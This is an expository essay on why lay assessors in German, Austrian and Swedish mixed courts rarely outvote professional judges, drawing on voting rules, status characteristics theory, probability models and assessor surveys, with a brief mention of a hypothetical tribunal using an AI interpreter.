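# Deference of lay assessors to professional judges in mixed courts, and what it suggests about tribunals with an AI interpreter

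## What a mixed court is and how deference is measured

In a mixed court, citizens without legal training sit beside professional judges, deliberate with them and vote on the same questions. Germans and Austrians call such a citizen a *Schöffe*, Swedes a *nämndeman*, and English writers a "lay assessor" or "lay judge". The lay assessor's vote normally counts for as much as that of the presiding judge, the professional who runs the hearing and leads the deliberation. Yet lay assessors rarely vote against the professional. Machura (2016) reports in *Understanding the German Mixed Tribunal* that lay assessors in Germany outvote the presiding judge only very occasionally.

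It is not obvious why mixed courts' decisions look nearly unanimous from outside, because any of three explanations would fit. The assessors may defer to the judge, meaning that they give up their own view because of who holds the opposing view, not because of that person's reasons. They may simply agree with the judge. Or the whole court, including the professionals, may habitually talk until everyone can accept one result.

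The same question arises for a hypothetical tribunal in which lay members sit beside an AI interpreter, a system that states what a fixed founding text requires. Their position would be much like that of lay assessors, because they would have an equal vote and a colleague who seems to know the law better.

### Where mixed courts exist

*Judgment by Peers* (Hans, Diamond and colleagues, 2024) cites a global survey in which close to two-thirds of countries rely to some extent on lay people to decide criminal cases. The figure includes mixed courts, juries, lay magistrates who sit without a professional judge, and community courts outside the official system. Mixed courts are the usual form of lay participation in the European Union. *Recent Developments about Lay Judges in the European Union* (Machura, Kutnjak Ivkovic and Hans, 2024) counts 18 member states with mixed criminal courts and 16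 with mixed civil courts. Only Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and the Netherlands have no lay participation in either kind of trial.

Germany alone has well over 100,000 lay judges, about 60,000 of them in the criminal courts. Rönnau reports in *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Justice System* that lay judges took part in only 137,615 of the 730,956 criminal proceedings that German courts settled in 2014, or about 19%. Professional judges sitting alone handle most minor offences.

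### Who sits, and who runs the case

The basic German panel, at the local court, has one professional judge and two lay assessors. It hears moderately serious cases, in which the prosecution expects a sentence of two to four years. More serious charges go to a grand criminal chamber at the regional court, with three professional judges (sometimes two) and two lay assessors. One professional judge and two lay assessors usually hear appeals against local court judgments. A Swedish district court usually has one professional judge and three lay judges. In Finland, a law that the parliament (Eduskunta) adopted in *Riksdagens svar 25/2014 rd* (2014) lets a district court try a criminal case with a presiding judge and two lay judges, or with three professional judges where the case calls for it.

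Unlike most jurors, lay assessors are not chosen by lot. Under Germany's Courts Constitution Act, which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English, each municipality compiles a list of candidates every five years, and two thirds of the members present in the municipal assembly must approve it. The list should reflect the population by sex, age, occupation and social status. A committee of a judge, an administrative official and seven local residents at the local court then selects the assessors for a five-year term, also by a two-thirds majority. Candidates must be German citizens and should be at least 25 and under 70 when the term begins. Judges, prosecutors, attorneys and police officers should not serve. Residents may nominate themselves, according to the City of Mainz, and an assessor may serve a further term. In Sweden, the municipal council elects the district court's lay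 judges under Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i rättegångsbalken* (2022), an amendment to the code of judicial procedure. Political parties supply the candidates.

This kind of selection gives one reason to expect real agreement with judges. German lay assessors tend to be middle-class, well educated, in their fifties or sixties and close to the main political parties, and Machura thinks their general values may often resemble those of the typical professional judge. They also gain experience, since an assessor in a German criminal court typically serves four to eight days a year, often hears several cases in a day, and may meet the same judge again.

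Assessors usually do not see the case file, the written record of the investigation. In German criminal courts the presiding judge reads it before the hearing and the lay assessors normally do not, which also affects how often the assessors prevail. The courts long justified this by the fear that an untrained person would confuse what the file contains with what witnesses said in court. Many legal scholars find that patronizing, and the courts have since relaxed the restriction. Once the prosecution has presented the accusation, assessors may read it along with the main facts that support it. Rönnau defends the remaining restriction. He argues that the file mostly reflects the police investigation and that readers tend, for psychological reasons, to hold on to a first, incriminating view, so an assessor who knows only the hearing can correct a judge who has read everything. He concedes that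 the restriction adds to the judge's advantage. In German commercial, labour and administrative courts, among others, lay judges have a full right to read the files.

The presiding judge also controls the order of business, questioning witnesses first and introducing most of the evidence. Siegismund, a justice ministry official with long experience in criminal chambers, writes in *The Function of Honorary Judges in Criminal Proceedings in Germany* that the presiding judge chairs the deliberation, puts the questions and collects the votes. At the local court, this judge opens with a version of the facts and discusses it with the assessors. The panel then considers which offence those facts amount to and what aggravates or mitigates it, and finally settles the sentence, which Siegismund found the most contentious part. The assessors can dispute how the judge frames a question, and the whole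 panel decides such disputes, but the assessors still start from the account of a judge who knows the case better than they do.

A jury differs on almost all of these points. In the United States, which Machura uses for his comparison, up to twelve jurors retire without the judge and decide on the facts, while the judge rules on law and procedure. The prosecution and defence present the evidence themselves, so neither judge nor jurors have read an investigation file. Jurors serve for one case. A lay assessor has wider power than a juror, deciding on law, procedure, facts and sentence together with the professional judge, but the judge is in the room throughout.

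The separation of judge and jury also makes juries easier to study. For their 1966 study of the American jury, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel could ask judges whether they would have decided cases differently from their juries, because each jury had produced its own verdict. A mixed court produces no separate lay verdict to compare with the judge's opinion. There may not even be a vote count, because German mixed courts seldom hold a formal vote. In Austria, by contrast, which has juries as well as mixed courts, jurors vote on written questions, and their foreman counts the votes and writes the result beside each question, according to JUSLINE's *§ 331 StPO*, an online text of the Austrian code of criminal procedure.

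### What the votes can do

When a German criminal court does vote, any decision against the defendant on guilt or on the legal consequences of the offence requires two thirds of the votes. This rule is in section 263 of the code of criminal procedure, available in English in the University of Nottingham's *Presumption of innocence*.

In the panel of one judge and two assessors, the two-thirds majority needed to convict is two votes, the same as a simple majority. Two assessors who agree can therefore convict a defendant whom the judge would acquit, or acquit one whom the judge would convict.

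A conviction needs a two-thirds majority, which is four votes in the grand chamber of three judges and two assessors. The two assessors can therefore block a conviction by voting together, but to convict they need two of the three judges. One assessor and one judge can also block a conviction. Siegismund thought this more likely in practice, with a "stubborn" professional and one assessor forcing a more lenient decision. In a chamber of two judges and two assessors, a conviction needs three votes, so the assessors can again block a conviction but not impose one.

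Sweden uses a different voting rule, set out in Svensk författningssamling (2018), under which the view of more than half the members prevails and a tie goes to the view more lenient to the defendant. If neither view is more lenient, the presiding judge's side wins, according to the full wording in Regeringen's *Kollegial handläggning i domstol*, a draft bill of the Swedish government. In a court of one judge and three lay judges, all three lay judges must therefore vote together to convict against the judge, but two are enough to acquit, because a tie of two against two goes to the defendant.

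Austria goes further in protecting the defendant. According to JUSLINE's *§ 41 StPO*, which gives the law as of November 2025, a simple majority decides and ties favour the accused, but a panel under section 32(1) of the code cannot find anyone guilty against the presiding judge's vote. Lay assessors on that panel can outvote the presiding judge on guilt only in the defendant's favour. This is a different power from outvoting the judge in a German local court, so a lower rate of outvoting in Austria would not by itself show that its assessors are more timid.

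The order in which members speak also matters, because anyone who speaks after the judge already knows what the judge thinks. In a German vote, the assessors go before the professionals so that they don't feel inhibited. The younger assessor goes first and the presiding judge last, though in larger panels a reporting judge, who has prepared the case, speaks before everyone. But Rönnau explains that in a panel with only one professional, that judge makes a proposal before the assessors vote. Under Swedish law, lay judges give their opinions after the professionals, and every member must state reasons. A lay assessor in the smaller panels of either country has therefore usually heard the judge's view before voting.

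Swedish lay judges have had individual votes only since 1983. Before that, they voted as a bench. Riksdagen's *Första lagutskottets utlåtande nr 4 år 1963* (1963), a parliamentary committee report, describes a system in which the lay bench prevailed over the judge only if all its members, or at least seven of them, agreed. Riksdagen's *Första lagutskottets utlåtande nr 9 år 1961* (1961) describes an older, stricter rule, under which the bench had seven to twelve members and could outvote the judge only if it was unanimous. The court recorded a lay judge's dissent only where the lay bench alone had determined the outcome. The files of that period would therefore contain very little lay dissent, and the recording rule would explain much of its absence.

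### Five things that studies count

Studies of how often lay assessors disagree with the judge measure at least five different things.

The most basic kind of disagreement is a difference in first opinions, when the assessor favours a different result from the judge at the end of the hearing, before they have discussed the case. Nobody can observe this in a real court, so researchers have to ask afterwards, and memory is unreliable because the discussion changes what people believe they thought. According to Machura, many participants leave the room with the impression that the final decision is more or less what they had in mind all along. An assessor whom the judge has subtly persuaded may therefore honestly report that there was no disagreement.

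A voiced disagreement is one that the assessor raises in the deliberation. Researchers again depend on what participants tell them, since the deliberation is secret and German law binds assessors to silence about it even after their term ends. A count of voiced disagreements leaves out assessors who disagreed but kept quiet, who probably include the most deferential ones.

A recorded dissent is a vote or written opinion against the majority of the court. Researchers can count dissents without relying on anyone's memory, but only where courts write them down. Swedish courts do, but German courts, except the Federal Constitutional Court, are not allowed to publish dissents, so no German archive of lay dissent exists. Lay dissents include only the votes that lay judges lost. When lay judges outvote the professional judge, the professional is the dissenter, as happened in a Swedish trial in December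 2021. After a complaint about that trial, the parliamentary ombudsman (JO) asked the district court how the dissenting judge had made sure that the written judgment matched the lay judges' reasons.

When most people ask whether lay assessors matter, they are thinking of how often the judge is outvoted by them. Because this count requires a vote, it misses the cases in which the judge gave way during the discussion. Counting changed outcomes includes both kinds of case. An outcome is changed when the court decides something other than what the judge would have decided alone, whether or not it came to a vote. The judge may have found an assessor's argument convincing, or the panel may have settled on a sentence between two proposals. To measure this, a researcher needs to know what the judge would have decided alone, and usually only the judge can say.

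These counts can differ widely. Siegismund, relying partly on an earlier study by Rennig, wrote that lay assessors and professional judges disagree fairly often. Yet in more than ten years in various criminal chambers, he never saw the assessors outvote the professionals. By his account, these courts would score high on voiced disagreement and zero on outvoting, though this is only one professional judge's recollection.

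Each explanation for rare dissent should lower a different set of these counts. If judge and assessors really agree, their first opinions seldom differ. If the assessors defer, first opinions often differ, but the differences disappear before anyone voices them or soon after. A third explanation is dissent aversion, which means changing a vote that would not alter the result in order to make the decision unanimous. An assessor who sees that the other two members have made up their minds may join them out of courtesy or to save everyone's time. This lowers the count of recorded dissents but not the counts of outvoted judges or changed outcomes, because by definition the vote made no difference to the result.

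### Why the outvoting rate is not enough

Machura objects to judging mixed courts by how often the lay members outvote the professional, a habit he attributes to American scholars. He argues first that police, prosecutors and a judge who reviews the file filter German criminal cases before the hearing, and that the remaining cases are mostly uncontentious. Many defendants plead guilty, whereas in the United States a plea bargain would keep such cases away from a jury. His second reason is the courts' culture, in which members talk until they seem to share one opinion and few panels take a formal vote.

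The first point is strong, because if most cases have an obvious answer, even entirely independent assessors would have a low outvoting rate. The second point supports the mixed court less than it may appear to. A consensus can form because each side moves towards the other or because the assessors move towards the judge, and an observer who sees only the agreed result cannot tell which. Machura shows that a low outvoting rate does not prove deference, but deference may still be present.

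To illustrate the difficulty, suppose that two courts, A and B, each hear 1,000 cases in panels of one judge and two lay assessors. A disagreement occurs when at least one assessor privately favours a different result from the judge, and it is maintained if at least one assessor still holds to it when the panel votes.

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Private disagreements | 50 | 300 |
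| Maintained to the vote | 40 | 30 |
| Won against the judge | 20 | 20 |
| Judge outvoted, share of all cases | 2% | 2% |
| Lay members gave way, share of disagreements | 20% | 90% |

The two courts have the same outvoting rate, but the assessors gave way in 10 of 50 disagreements in court A and in 270 of 300 in court B. Counting the disagreements that lay members maintained would hardly help, since these come to 4% of cases in A and 3% in B. The success rate among maintained disagreements would mislead, because it is 50% in A and 67% in B, which would suggest that assessors have more influence in B, where they nearly always give way. The courts can be told apart only by knowing how many private disagreements there were, and that is the hardest of the five counts to obtain.

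Even the 90% does not measure deference. In some of the 270 cases in court B, a lone assessor may have gone along with the judge because she could not have changed the result and saw no point in dissenting. In others, the judge may have pointed out that the assessor had misread the statute or forgotten a witness. An assessor who changes her mind for that reason has been persuaded by a good argument and has not deferred in the relevant sense. To separate persuasion from deference, a researcher would have to keep the argument the same and vary only who makes it, which no real court allows.

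## Why lay members might give way to a professional

The same argument may count for more when a judge makes it than when a lay assessor does. Several researchers of mixed courts explain this with status characteristics theory, a sociological theory that people working on a task as a group give more influence to the members they expect more from. Lay assessors may also give way for reasons unrelated to status, and sometimes they would be right to, because the judge is more likely to have the correct answer.

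### How status becomes influence

The theory began as an attempt to explain why people's standing outside a small group often determined their influence inside it, even when that standing had no obvious bearing on the task (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, *Status Characteristics and Expectation States*, 1965). In a study of three-man Air Force crews, rank affected the discussion in much the same way across four tasks, although some tasks were much further from an officer's work than others. In studies of juries, sex and occupation predicted who became foreman and who had influence.

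Berger and colleagues start their explanation with a member who wants the group to succeed. She must decide quickly whose suggestions to follow, but she has never seen the others do this task. She does know their rank, occupation or sex, so she relies on the beliefs she shares with her society about what such people are good at.

A status characteristic is an attribute with at least two states that people value differently and connect with ability. People use a specific characteristic, such as legal training or experience on the bench, to judge how well someone will do at a particular kind of task. They use a diffuse characteristic, such as education, occupation, age or gender, to judge how well someone will do at tasks in general as well as at particular ones.

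Burrill (2018), in *Testing the Strict Dependence Argument*, sets out a fuller version of the theory from 1977. It applies only to groups whose members mainly want to complete a task and need everyone's contribution to do so. Burrill gives juries as an example, and a mixed court seems to qualify too, since it must reach a judgment and every member has a vote.

This version has five assumptions. The first, the salience assumption, is that members notice every characteristic on which they differ or which they think matters for the task. The second, which sociologists call the burden-of-proof assumption, is that members treat what they have noticed as relevant unless something specifically shows that it isn't. For example, members of a panel will tend to expect a company director to be a better judge of a witness than a cleaner, even if nobody argues for this, until someone gives them a reason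 not to.

The sequencing assumption is that expectations persist after the people who prompted them have left, so an assessor who has come to expect little of herself beside one judge may still do so when another takes over. The combining assumption, also called aggregation, is that members add together everything they have noticed about a person instead of picking out one characteristic. Finally, a member's position in the group depends on how much more or less the group expects of that member than of the others.

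Groups ask high-status members for their opinions more often. These members also contribute more, receive more approval and change other people's minds more often than others change theirs. Low-status members usually share the beliefs that gave them their status. Corby, Burgess and colleagues explain in *Lay and Professional Judges in Europe's Labour Courts* that low-status members defer because they think it will help the group do its task well. On this account, a judge can dominate a panel without silencing anyone or even wanting to dominate.

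Sociologists dispute parts of this theory. *Status Characteristics and Performance Expectations* (2002) argues that the theory's burden-of-proof assumption is inconsistent with its idea of a general expectation about a person's ability. It proposes a reformulation that makes different predictions in a wide range of situations.

### The formula, with a worked case

The 1977 version has a formula for combining characteristics. It represents each characteristic as chains of links between a person and success or failure at the task. Suppose a judge and an assessor differ only in occupation, and the judge's is the more respected. A chain of four links runs from the judge to that occupation, then to general ability, then to ability at this task, and then to success. A second chain, of five links, runs from the judge to failure through the assessor's less respected occupation. It also counts in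 the judge's favour, because having one occupation rules out having the other.

Longer chains have weaker effects. Burrill uses a function by the sociologist Fisek, in which a chain of *i* links has the strength

f(i) = 1 − exp(−2.618^(2 − i))

The strength is 0.317 for three links, 0.136 for four and 0.054 for five. The chains in a person's favour, with lengths from *i* to *n*, combine into

e⁺ = 1 − (1 − f(i)) × … × (1 − f(n))

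The chains against the person combine in the same way into a negative number, e⁻. The sum of e⁺ and e⁻ measures what the group expects of that person. One person's expectation advantage over another is the first person's sum minus the second's.

For the judge, the sum is 1 − (1 − 0.136)(1 − 0.054), or about 0.183. The assessor has the same chains with the signs reversed, so the assessor's sum is −0.183 and the judge's advantage is 0.366. If the judge also has the more respected education, the advantage rises to 0.664. This is less than double because each further characteristic favoring the same person adds less than the one before.

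Now suppose that the assessor is 60 and the judge 35, in a society that credits older people with more ability. The judge then has 0.332 in favour and 0.183 against, a net 0.149, and the advantage over the assessor falls to about 0.30. The assessor's age reduces the judge's advantage by more than the judge's education increased it, because age is the only characteristic in the assessor's favour and no others on that side weaken its effect.

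This example leaves out legal training, which is probably the most important difference between the judge and the assessor. The formula gives more weight to characteristics with shorter chains, and legal training is closer to the task of judging than education or age. Corby and colleagues likewise say that specific characteristics are more salient than diffuse ones and can override them. An older assessor with a distinguished career may therefore still expect the judge to do better.

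In the usual experiment, two people each make a first choice, learn that they disagree and then make a final choice. Researchers estimate the probability that a person keeps the first choice as *m* + *q* × (expectation advantage), where *m* is the general tendency of the participants' population to resist influence and *q* measures how strongly expectations affect behaviour. If *q* were zero, status would make no difference. Researchers cannot estimate *q* this way for a real mixed court because they cannot observe the members' first opinions.

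The experimental evidence is mixed. Burrill moved participants from a partner of one status to a partner of another and measured how long they took to answer. If behaviour follows expectations closely, a person should hesitate more beside a higher-status partner and less beside a lower-status one. Participants who started with low expectations of themselves took longer over their first choices, but not over their final ones. Changing the partner did not change response times as predicted. Burrill considered whether the experiment had failed to create strong expectations, which would make it a weak test. Hesitation is also only a sign of low expectations, and a person may hesitate without giving way.

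### Applying the theory to mixed courts

Sanja Kutnjak Ivković has done the most to apply the theory to mixed courts. *Ears of the Deaf* (2015) analyses the mixed tribunal as a task-oriented, formal and heterogeneous group, using four hypotheses from the theory: salience, burden of proof, aggregation and translation (the step from expectations to behaviour). Legal training and experience on the bench separate the judge from the lay assessors in every case, so everyone notices them. Their relevance to a legal decision is obvious and needs no proof. Differences in education and occupation often add to them. The judge should therefore speak more, be better received and usually prevail in disagreements. Answers to Kutnjak Ivković's questionnaires from Croatia largely fitted these predictions. In *Empirical Research into the Relationships between Professional and Lay Judges*, Badó, Feleky and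 Lőrinczi (2018) used the theory to predict a similar hierarchy in Hungary, even though the tribunal's members have equal legal rights.

The theory is harder to test in a mixed court because the court is a formal group. In an informal group nobody has been put in charge, so if one member does most of the talking, status is a good explanation. A presiding judge has to run the hearing and the deliberation, and would do most of the talking even if the assessors thought themselves equally able. Researchers therefore cannot tell from speaking time whether the judge talks most because of the office or because the members expect the judge to be more able.

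Machura notes that junior professional judges in Germany also seldom ask questions during hearings. An authoritarian presiding judge silences them as well as the lay assessors, because the junior judges' careers depend on him. They have legal training, so they are unlikely to stay quiet because they doubt their legal competence. Their silence suggests that the presiding judge's position can keep people quiet by itself, although career worries cannot explain why lay assessors stay silent.

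A better test would hold the formal role constant and vary status. Two assessors on the same panel have the same powers, so if the theory is right, the one with the more respected occupation should speak more and have more influence. The same assessor should also defer less to a judge whose status is closer to her own, a comparison that is especially useful because it holds her personality constant too.

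Labour courts offer another comparison, because their lay judges have experience as employees or as employers and managers. Their workplace knowledge is a specific characteristic that favours them, and it should reduce the professional's advantage when the case depends on it. Corby and colleagues interviewed 177 people in Britain, Germany and France and found that the professional judge's dominance varied with each country's institutions and with how much workplace knowledge mattered in its courts, much as the theory predicts. However, many interviewees also said that some lay judges were readier than others to challenge the professional, and others said that some professionals were more inclusive. The three countries' courts also differ in several ways at once. In Britain, for instance, lay judges sit almost only on discrimination cases, whereas in Germany they sit on virtually all cases.

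Corby and colleagues also discuss the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's older idea that lawyers prevail because they have mastered the rules and language of law. In his view, a lay person's sense that something is unfair counts only once someone turns it into a legal argument. If Bourdieu is right, an assessor's objections should succeed much more often once she has learned to put them in legal terms, even if her education, occupation and age have not changed.

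### Other reasons to give way

A researcher has to establish that an assessor disagreed before asking why she gave way. According to Hans and colleagues, courts often reappoint lay judges whose background and attitudes resemble a professional judge's. This should produce more real agreement, but also narrow the status gap between judge and assessors.

These two effects lead to opposite predictions about open disagreement. If dissent is rare because members really agree, panels whose lay members resemble the judge should disagree less than other panels. If it is rare because assessors defer to the judge's status, such panels may well disagree more openly, because their assessors feel more entitled to speak. The most direct evidence would be a private note of each member's view before the deliberation. If those notes nearly always matched, the lack of dissent would mostly reflect real agreement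 rather than deference.

#### Unequal information

An assessor who has not read the case file may give way simply because the judge knows more about the case. She may think the file answers her doubt. From outside, this looks like deference to status, but letting her read the file should reduce it, even though the judge's training and office stay the same. It should also be weaker on points that depend only on what everyone saw in court, such as whether a witness seemed sure of himself.

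Not all lay judges in German administrative courts use their right to read the file. Machura found that those who had not read it succeeded less often with a dissenting opinion. This fits the information account, although more assertive lay judges may also be more likely to read the file.

#### A norm of consensus

According to Machura, the German habit of talking until the members agree rests on the assumption that agreement best serves truth and justice. An assessor who follows this norm may drop an objection to reach agreement while still trusting her own judgment.

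If lay members give way because the panel wants consensus, dissent should also be rare when professional judges sit together without lay members. On mixed panels, the judge should move towards the assessors' view about as often as they move towards the judge's, at least when both sides start equally sure. If the assessors do nearly all the moving, a general preference for agreement cannot explain the imbalance.

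Dissent aversion, which researchers have measured in Nordic courts, is a narrower motive. On a German panel of one judge and two assessors, it could explain why an assessor who is alone in disagreeing gives way to the other two members, but not why two assessors who agree with each other would give way to the judge.

#### The warning about appeal

A judge can also tell the assessors that a higher court will see the case differently. Machura calls this a powerful argument that is always available. He also cites an Austrian study by Frassine, Piska and Zeisel in which professional judges might persuade dissenting assessors by citing the courts' usual practice, which only the professionals know. One lay assessor in Machura's own study said that the judge is often asked how similar cases ended, and can steer the decision by answering.

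Assessors can seldom check a judge's warning that their decision would be overturned on appeal, and the judge may be able to make it come true. Machura mentions outvoted judges who put obvious mistakes into the written judgment so that the court of appeal would overturn it. An assessor who believes the warning may still think her own decision is right, but give way because insisting on it seems pointless.

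The motive to avoid being overturned on appeal should disappear where no higher court can review the point. French labour courts offer a possible comparison. When Corby and colleagues wrote, a party could appeal on the facts only if the amount in dispute was over €4,000. When the lay judges in these courts cannot agree and a case goes to a professional judge, a warning about an appeal on the facts should influence them only above that amount. Under the other explanations, there should be no sudden change at €4,000.

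#### Readiness to accept authority

Some people are more willing than others to accept what an authority tells them, which Machura describes using the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's concept of power distance. People with a high power distance orientation accept that those in authority decide, while people with a low one feel entitled to a say, as Machura thinks the ideal lay judge does. In his surveys, most assessors were not especially deferential in this sense, and the orientation was not a major influence overall.

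Status characteristics theory explains deference by the differences between two people, whereas power distance orientation is a trait that an assessor brings to every panel. An assessor with a high power distance orientation should give way to most presiding judges, whatever their age or gender, and probably to bosses and officials outside the court as well. Two assessors with the same education and occupation might react differently to the same judge. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to observe each assessor with several judges and each judge with several assessors.

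### When giving way is rational

None of this shows that assessors ought to resist. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and both seem equally likely at the start. The members form their judgments independently, and each has a known probability *p* of being right. Each member's support for an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by p/(1 − p). Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the best method gives each member the weight ln(p/(1 − p)) and chooses the answer with the greater total weight.

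A judge who is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. Two assessors together should outweigh that judge only if they are right often enough.

| Each assessor is right | Weight of one assessor | Weight of both together | Majority vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 0.85 | 1.69 | 86.8% of the time |
| 75% of the time | 1.10 | 2.20 | 90.0% of the time |
| 80% of the time | 1.39 | 2.77 | 92.8% of the time |

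The majority is right if the judge and at least one assessor are right, or if the judge is wrong and both assessors are right. If the judge is right 90% of the time and each assessor 70%, the majority is right with probability 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.868, so the panel does worse than the judge would alone. When both of these assessors disagree with the judge, they should give way, because the judge is still right in about 62% of such cases. If each assessor is right 80% of the time, the judge is right in only 36% of such cases, and the assessors should hold out. At 75%, the judge and the two assessors are equally likely to be right when they disagree.

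An assessor who gives way on this basis is still deferring, since no argument has persuaded her. Deference can therefore make a court more accurate, but only if the assessor has a reasonable idea of how often each member is right. Courts don't record this, and in many cases nobody ever learns the true answer. People then rely on signs of competence, and the burden-of-proof assumption implies that they will count occupation or gender as a sign until someone shows them otherwise. Legal training probably makes a judge more accurate about law, but a respected occupation may not indicate how well someone can tell whether a witness is lying.

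Each member's probability of being right also changes from one question to another. Machura cites an experienced judge who thought lay assessors no less qualified than professionals to understand what had happened and to decide the punishment. On that view, the professional is better only at applying the letter of the law to the case. If all three members are right about a disputed fact 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, so no member should defer to another. An assessor who works in the trade at issue and is right about a trade practice 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, more than the judge's.

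This suggests how to tell rational deference from deference to status. Rational assessors would give way on the interpretation of a statute but keep their own view of facts they understand as well as the judge does. They would trust a judge less after seeing the judge make mistakes, and would disregard the judge's gender unless it predicted accuracy. Assessors who defer to status would also give way on questions where the judge has no special ability.

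#### Errors that members share

The calculation assumes the members' errors are independent, but they hear the same witnesses and may make the same mistake. Suppose the judge is still right 90% of the time and each assessor 80%, but in 5% of cases something misleads all three. If their errors are otherwise independent, the majority is right 91.3% of the time instead of 92.8%. If the misleading cases make up 10%, they account for all the judge's errors, so the assessors can never correct the judge. The majority is then right only 88.9% of the time, less often than the judge alone.

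The assessors may also share errors that the judge does not. If both have read the same newspaper story and always make the same mistakes, they are in effect one assessor with two votes. The majority then always follows them, so it is right only as often as they are, 80% of the time. The judge should not treat their agreement as two independent opinions.

Assessors are also less useful when they make the same errors as the judge. If Rönnau is right that the case file can prejudice its readers, assessors who have not read it are less likely to repeat the judge's mistake. But they lose this advantage if they hear the judge's opinion before forming their own, and the vote of an assessor who simply copies that opinion adds no information.

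#### Questions of value

The weights make sense only if the question has a correct answer, because *p* is the probability that a member gets it right. There is a correct answer to whether the defendant was at the scene, but there may not be one to how many months in prison he deserves or whether his conduct was reasonable. Without one, there is no *p* to put into the formula. A judge can know more than an assessor about the permitted range of sentences and what other courts have imposed without being 90% likely to know what sentence is deserved.

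One common reason for having lay members is that judging a case involves values, and people from outside the courts bring a wider range of them. If lay members defer to the judge on values because the judge knows the law better, the court loses that contribution.

Status characteristics theory has a related limit, since it applies only to groups whose members believe their task has a correct answer, whether or not it does. Assessors who regard the sentence as a matter of opinion may therefore argue about it more freely than about guilt, which would fit Siegismund's observation that the sentence was the most contentious part of the deliberation. But if a judge presents the usual sentence as the correct one, the same assessors may start to defer, even though they have learned only how other courts decide.

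## What judges and assessors report in Germany and Austria

Because deliberations are secret, researchers in Germany and Austria have mostly had to rely on what judges and assessors tell them afterwards. For *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts* (1972), Casper and Zeisel surveyed presiding judges about their experience with lay assessors. These judges had to remember what the assessors had thought before the panel settled on a result, because there was no separate lay verdict as there had been in Zeisel's earlier jury study with Kalven.

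Gerhard Casper later summarised the findings favourably. He said that German lay judges exercise independent judgment in criminal cases and serve much the same purpose as American juries, by bringing the community's values and experience into the decision. Machura quotes this summary and agrees with it. Stanislaw Pomorski, a Polish legal scholar who taught in the United States, rated the German assessors' influence lower. In *Lay Judges in the Polish Criminal Courts* (1975), he cited the same study when he judged that Polish lay judges influenced verdicts substantially more than German ones. The German researcher Christoph Rennig also concluded that people saw the assessors' general influence as fairly low. Machura (2009), in *Geschworenen- und Schöffengericht*, describes Rennig's 1993 study as the most thorough on how assessors and judges reach decisions in the criminal courts.

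Both readings can be right, because an assessor can think independently and still seldom change the result. But presiding judges' reports are weak evidence of independence, because judges cannot tell whether an assessor who agrees with them reached that view alone or silently adopted theirs.

The kinds of cases in which assessors and professional judges disagreed are somewhat better evidence of independence. In Poland, lay judges generally wanted milder sentences than the professionals, but harsher ones for robbery and for offences against the person or public order. According to Pomorski, Casper and Zeisel noticed the same tendencies in Germany, though less clearly. Assessors who merely copied the judge would not differ from him in a consistent pattern, so at least some of them must have had their own ideas about punishment and expressed them.

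Casper and Zeisel also doubted that a professional judge has special authority on the sentence, because they thought nobody is an expert on how to weigh deterring the defendant against deterring everyone else. Pomorski found this a bit extreme, since judges help keep sentences uniform and in line with general policy.

### The Austrian study

*Der Laienrichter im Strafprozess (Lay Judges in Criminal Courts)* (Casper and Zeisel, 1979) includes a companion study of Austria by Ingrid Frassine, Karl Piska and Zeisel. It covers only the views of professional judges. Thirty years later Machura knew of no other empirical study of Austria's mixed courts and juries, so apparently nobody had yet asked Austrian assessors how often they disagreed or why they gave way. According to the study, a judge can win over dissenting assessors by citing the courts' usual practice. This remark is still useful because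 it comes from research among professional judges, who had little reason to exaggerate their influence over their lay colleagues.

The shortage of evidence mattered in 2009, when the Austrian government was planning to reform lay participation. The justice minister, Claudia Bandion-Ortner, wanted professional judges to decide on guilt together with the jurors. Gerhard Benn-Ibler, president of the bar association, objected that judges would influence the jurors so strongly, simply by being judges, that the jurors could no longer decide freely. To save money, the minister also wanted to cut the number of professional judges in the mixed courts from two to one. Machura thought this cut might strengthen the assessors, who would then outnumber the professionals.

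### What German assessors report

Several German researchers have put questions to lay assessors. In 1972, Ekkehard Klausa surveyed professional and lay judges in different branches of the courts and concluded that lay judges can contribute only where the professionals accept them as partners. Two years later, Gerfried Schiffmann reached a similar conclusion about the administrative courts, where citizens challenge decisions of public authorities. He added that the assessors must be able and willing to engage with what the professionals propose.

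In 1996 and 1997 Machura collected questionnaires from 151 assessors at the local court in Bochum and interviewed 51 of them for between half an hour and two hours. He then surveyed 417 assessors at the local court in Frankfurt, the busiest criminal court in Germany. In 2000 he surveyed 301 assessors from administrative courts in Hesse, in the west, and Saxony-Anhalt, in the former East Germany. He asked all three groups a question from Rennig's study about what the court would have done without its lay members.

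| The court would have decided differently in | Bochum | Frankfurt | Administrative courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all cases | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Most cases | 10.6% | 8.8% | 1.4% |
| Some cases | 66.2% | 62.5% | 45.7% |
| Almost no cases | 19.9% | 21.2% | 52.6% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 6.4% | – |

More than 70% of the criminal assessors and just under half of the administrative court assessors therefore thought that lay members had changed the outcome of at least some cases. They may have been counting a fellow assessor's influence as well as their own.

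These are percentages of assessors rather than cases, so they are compatible with a low rate of changed outcomes. Suppose an assessor sat six days a year and heard two cases a day, or 48 cases over what was then a four-year term. If lay members changed the outcome in only 3% of cases, about 77% of such assessors would see this at least once. For three quarters of them to see it at least twice, which is perhaps the more natural meaning of "some cases", the rate would have to be about 5.5%. But more than half of the Frankfurt assessors were in their first year, and newcomers are less likely to have seen a changed outcome. For three quarters of assessors with only 12 cases each to have seen at least one, the rate would have to be around 11%.

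Machura found that the Bochum court had an almost family atmosphere and welcomed lay judges, who tended to see offenders as prodigal sons in need of reform. In Frankfurt, the assessors were more punitive and the professional judges were more concerned to finish cases quickly. Yet similar shares of assessors in the two courts thought that lay members had changed some outcomes, even though haste should leave less room for lay influence. Among those who answered, the figures were 80% in Bochum and 77% in Frankfurt, a difference that could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

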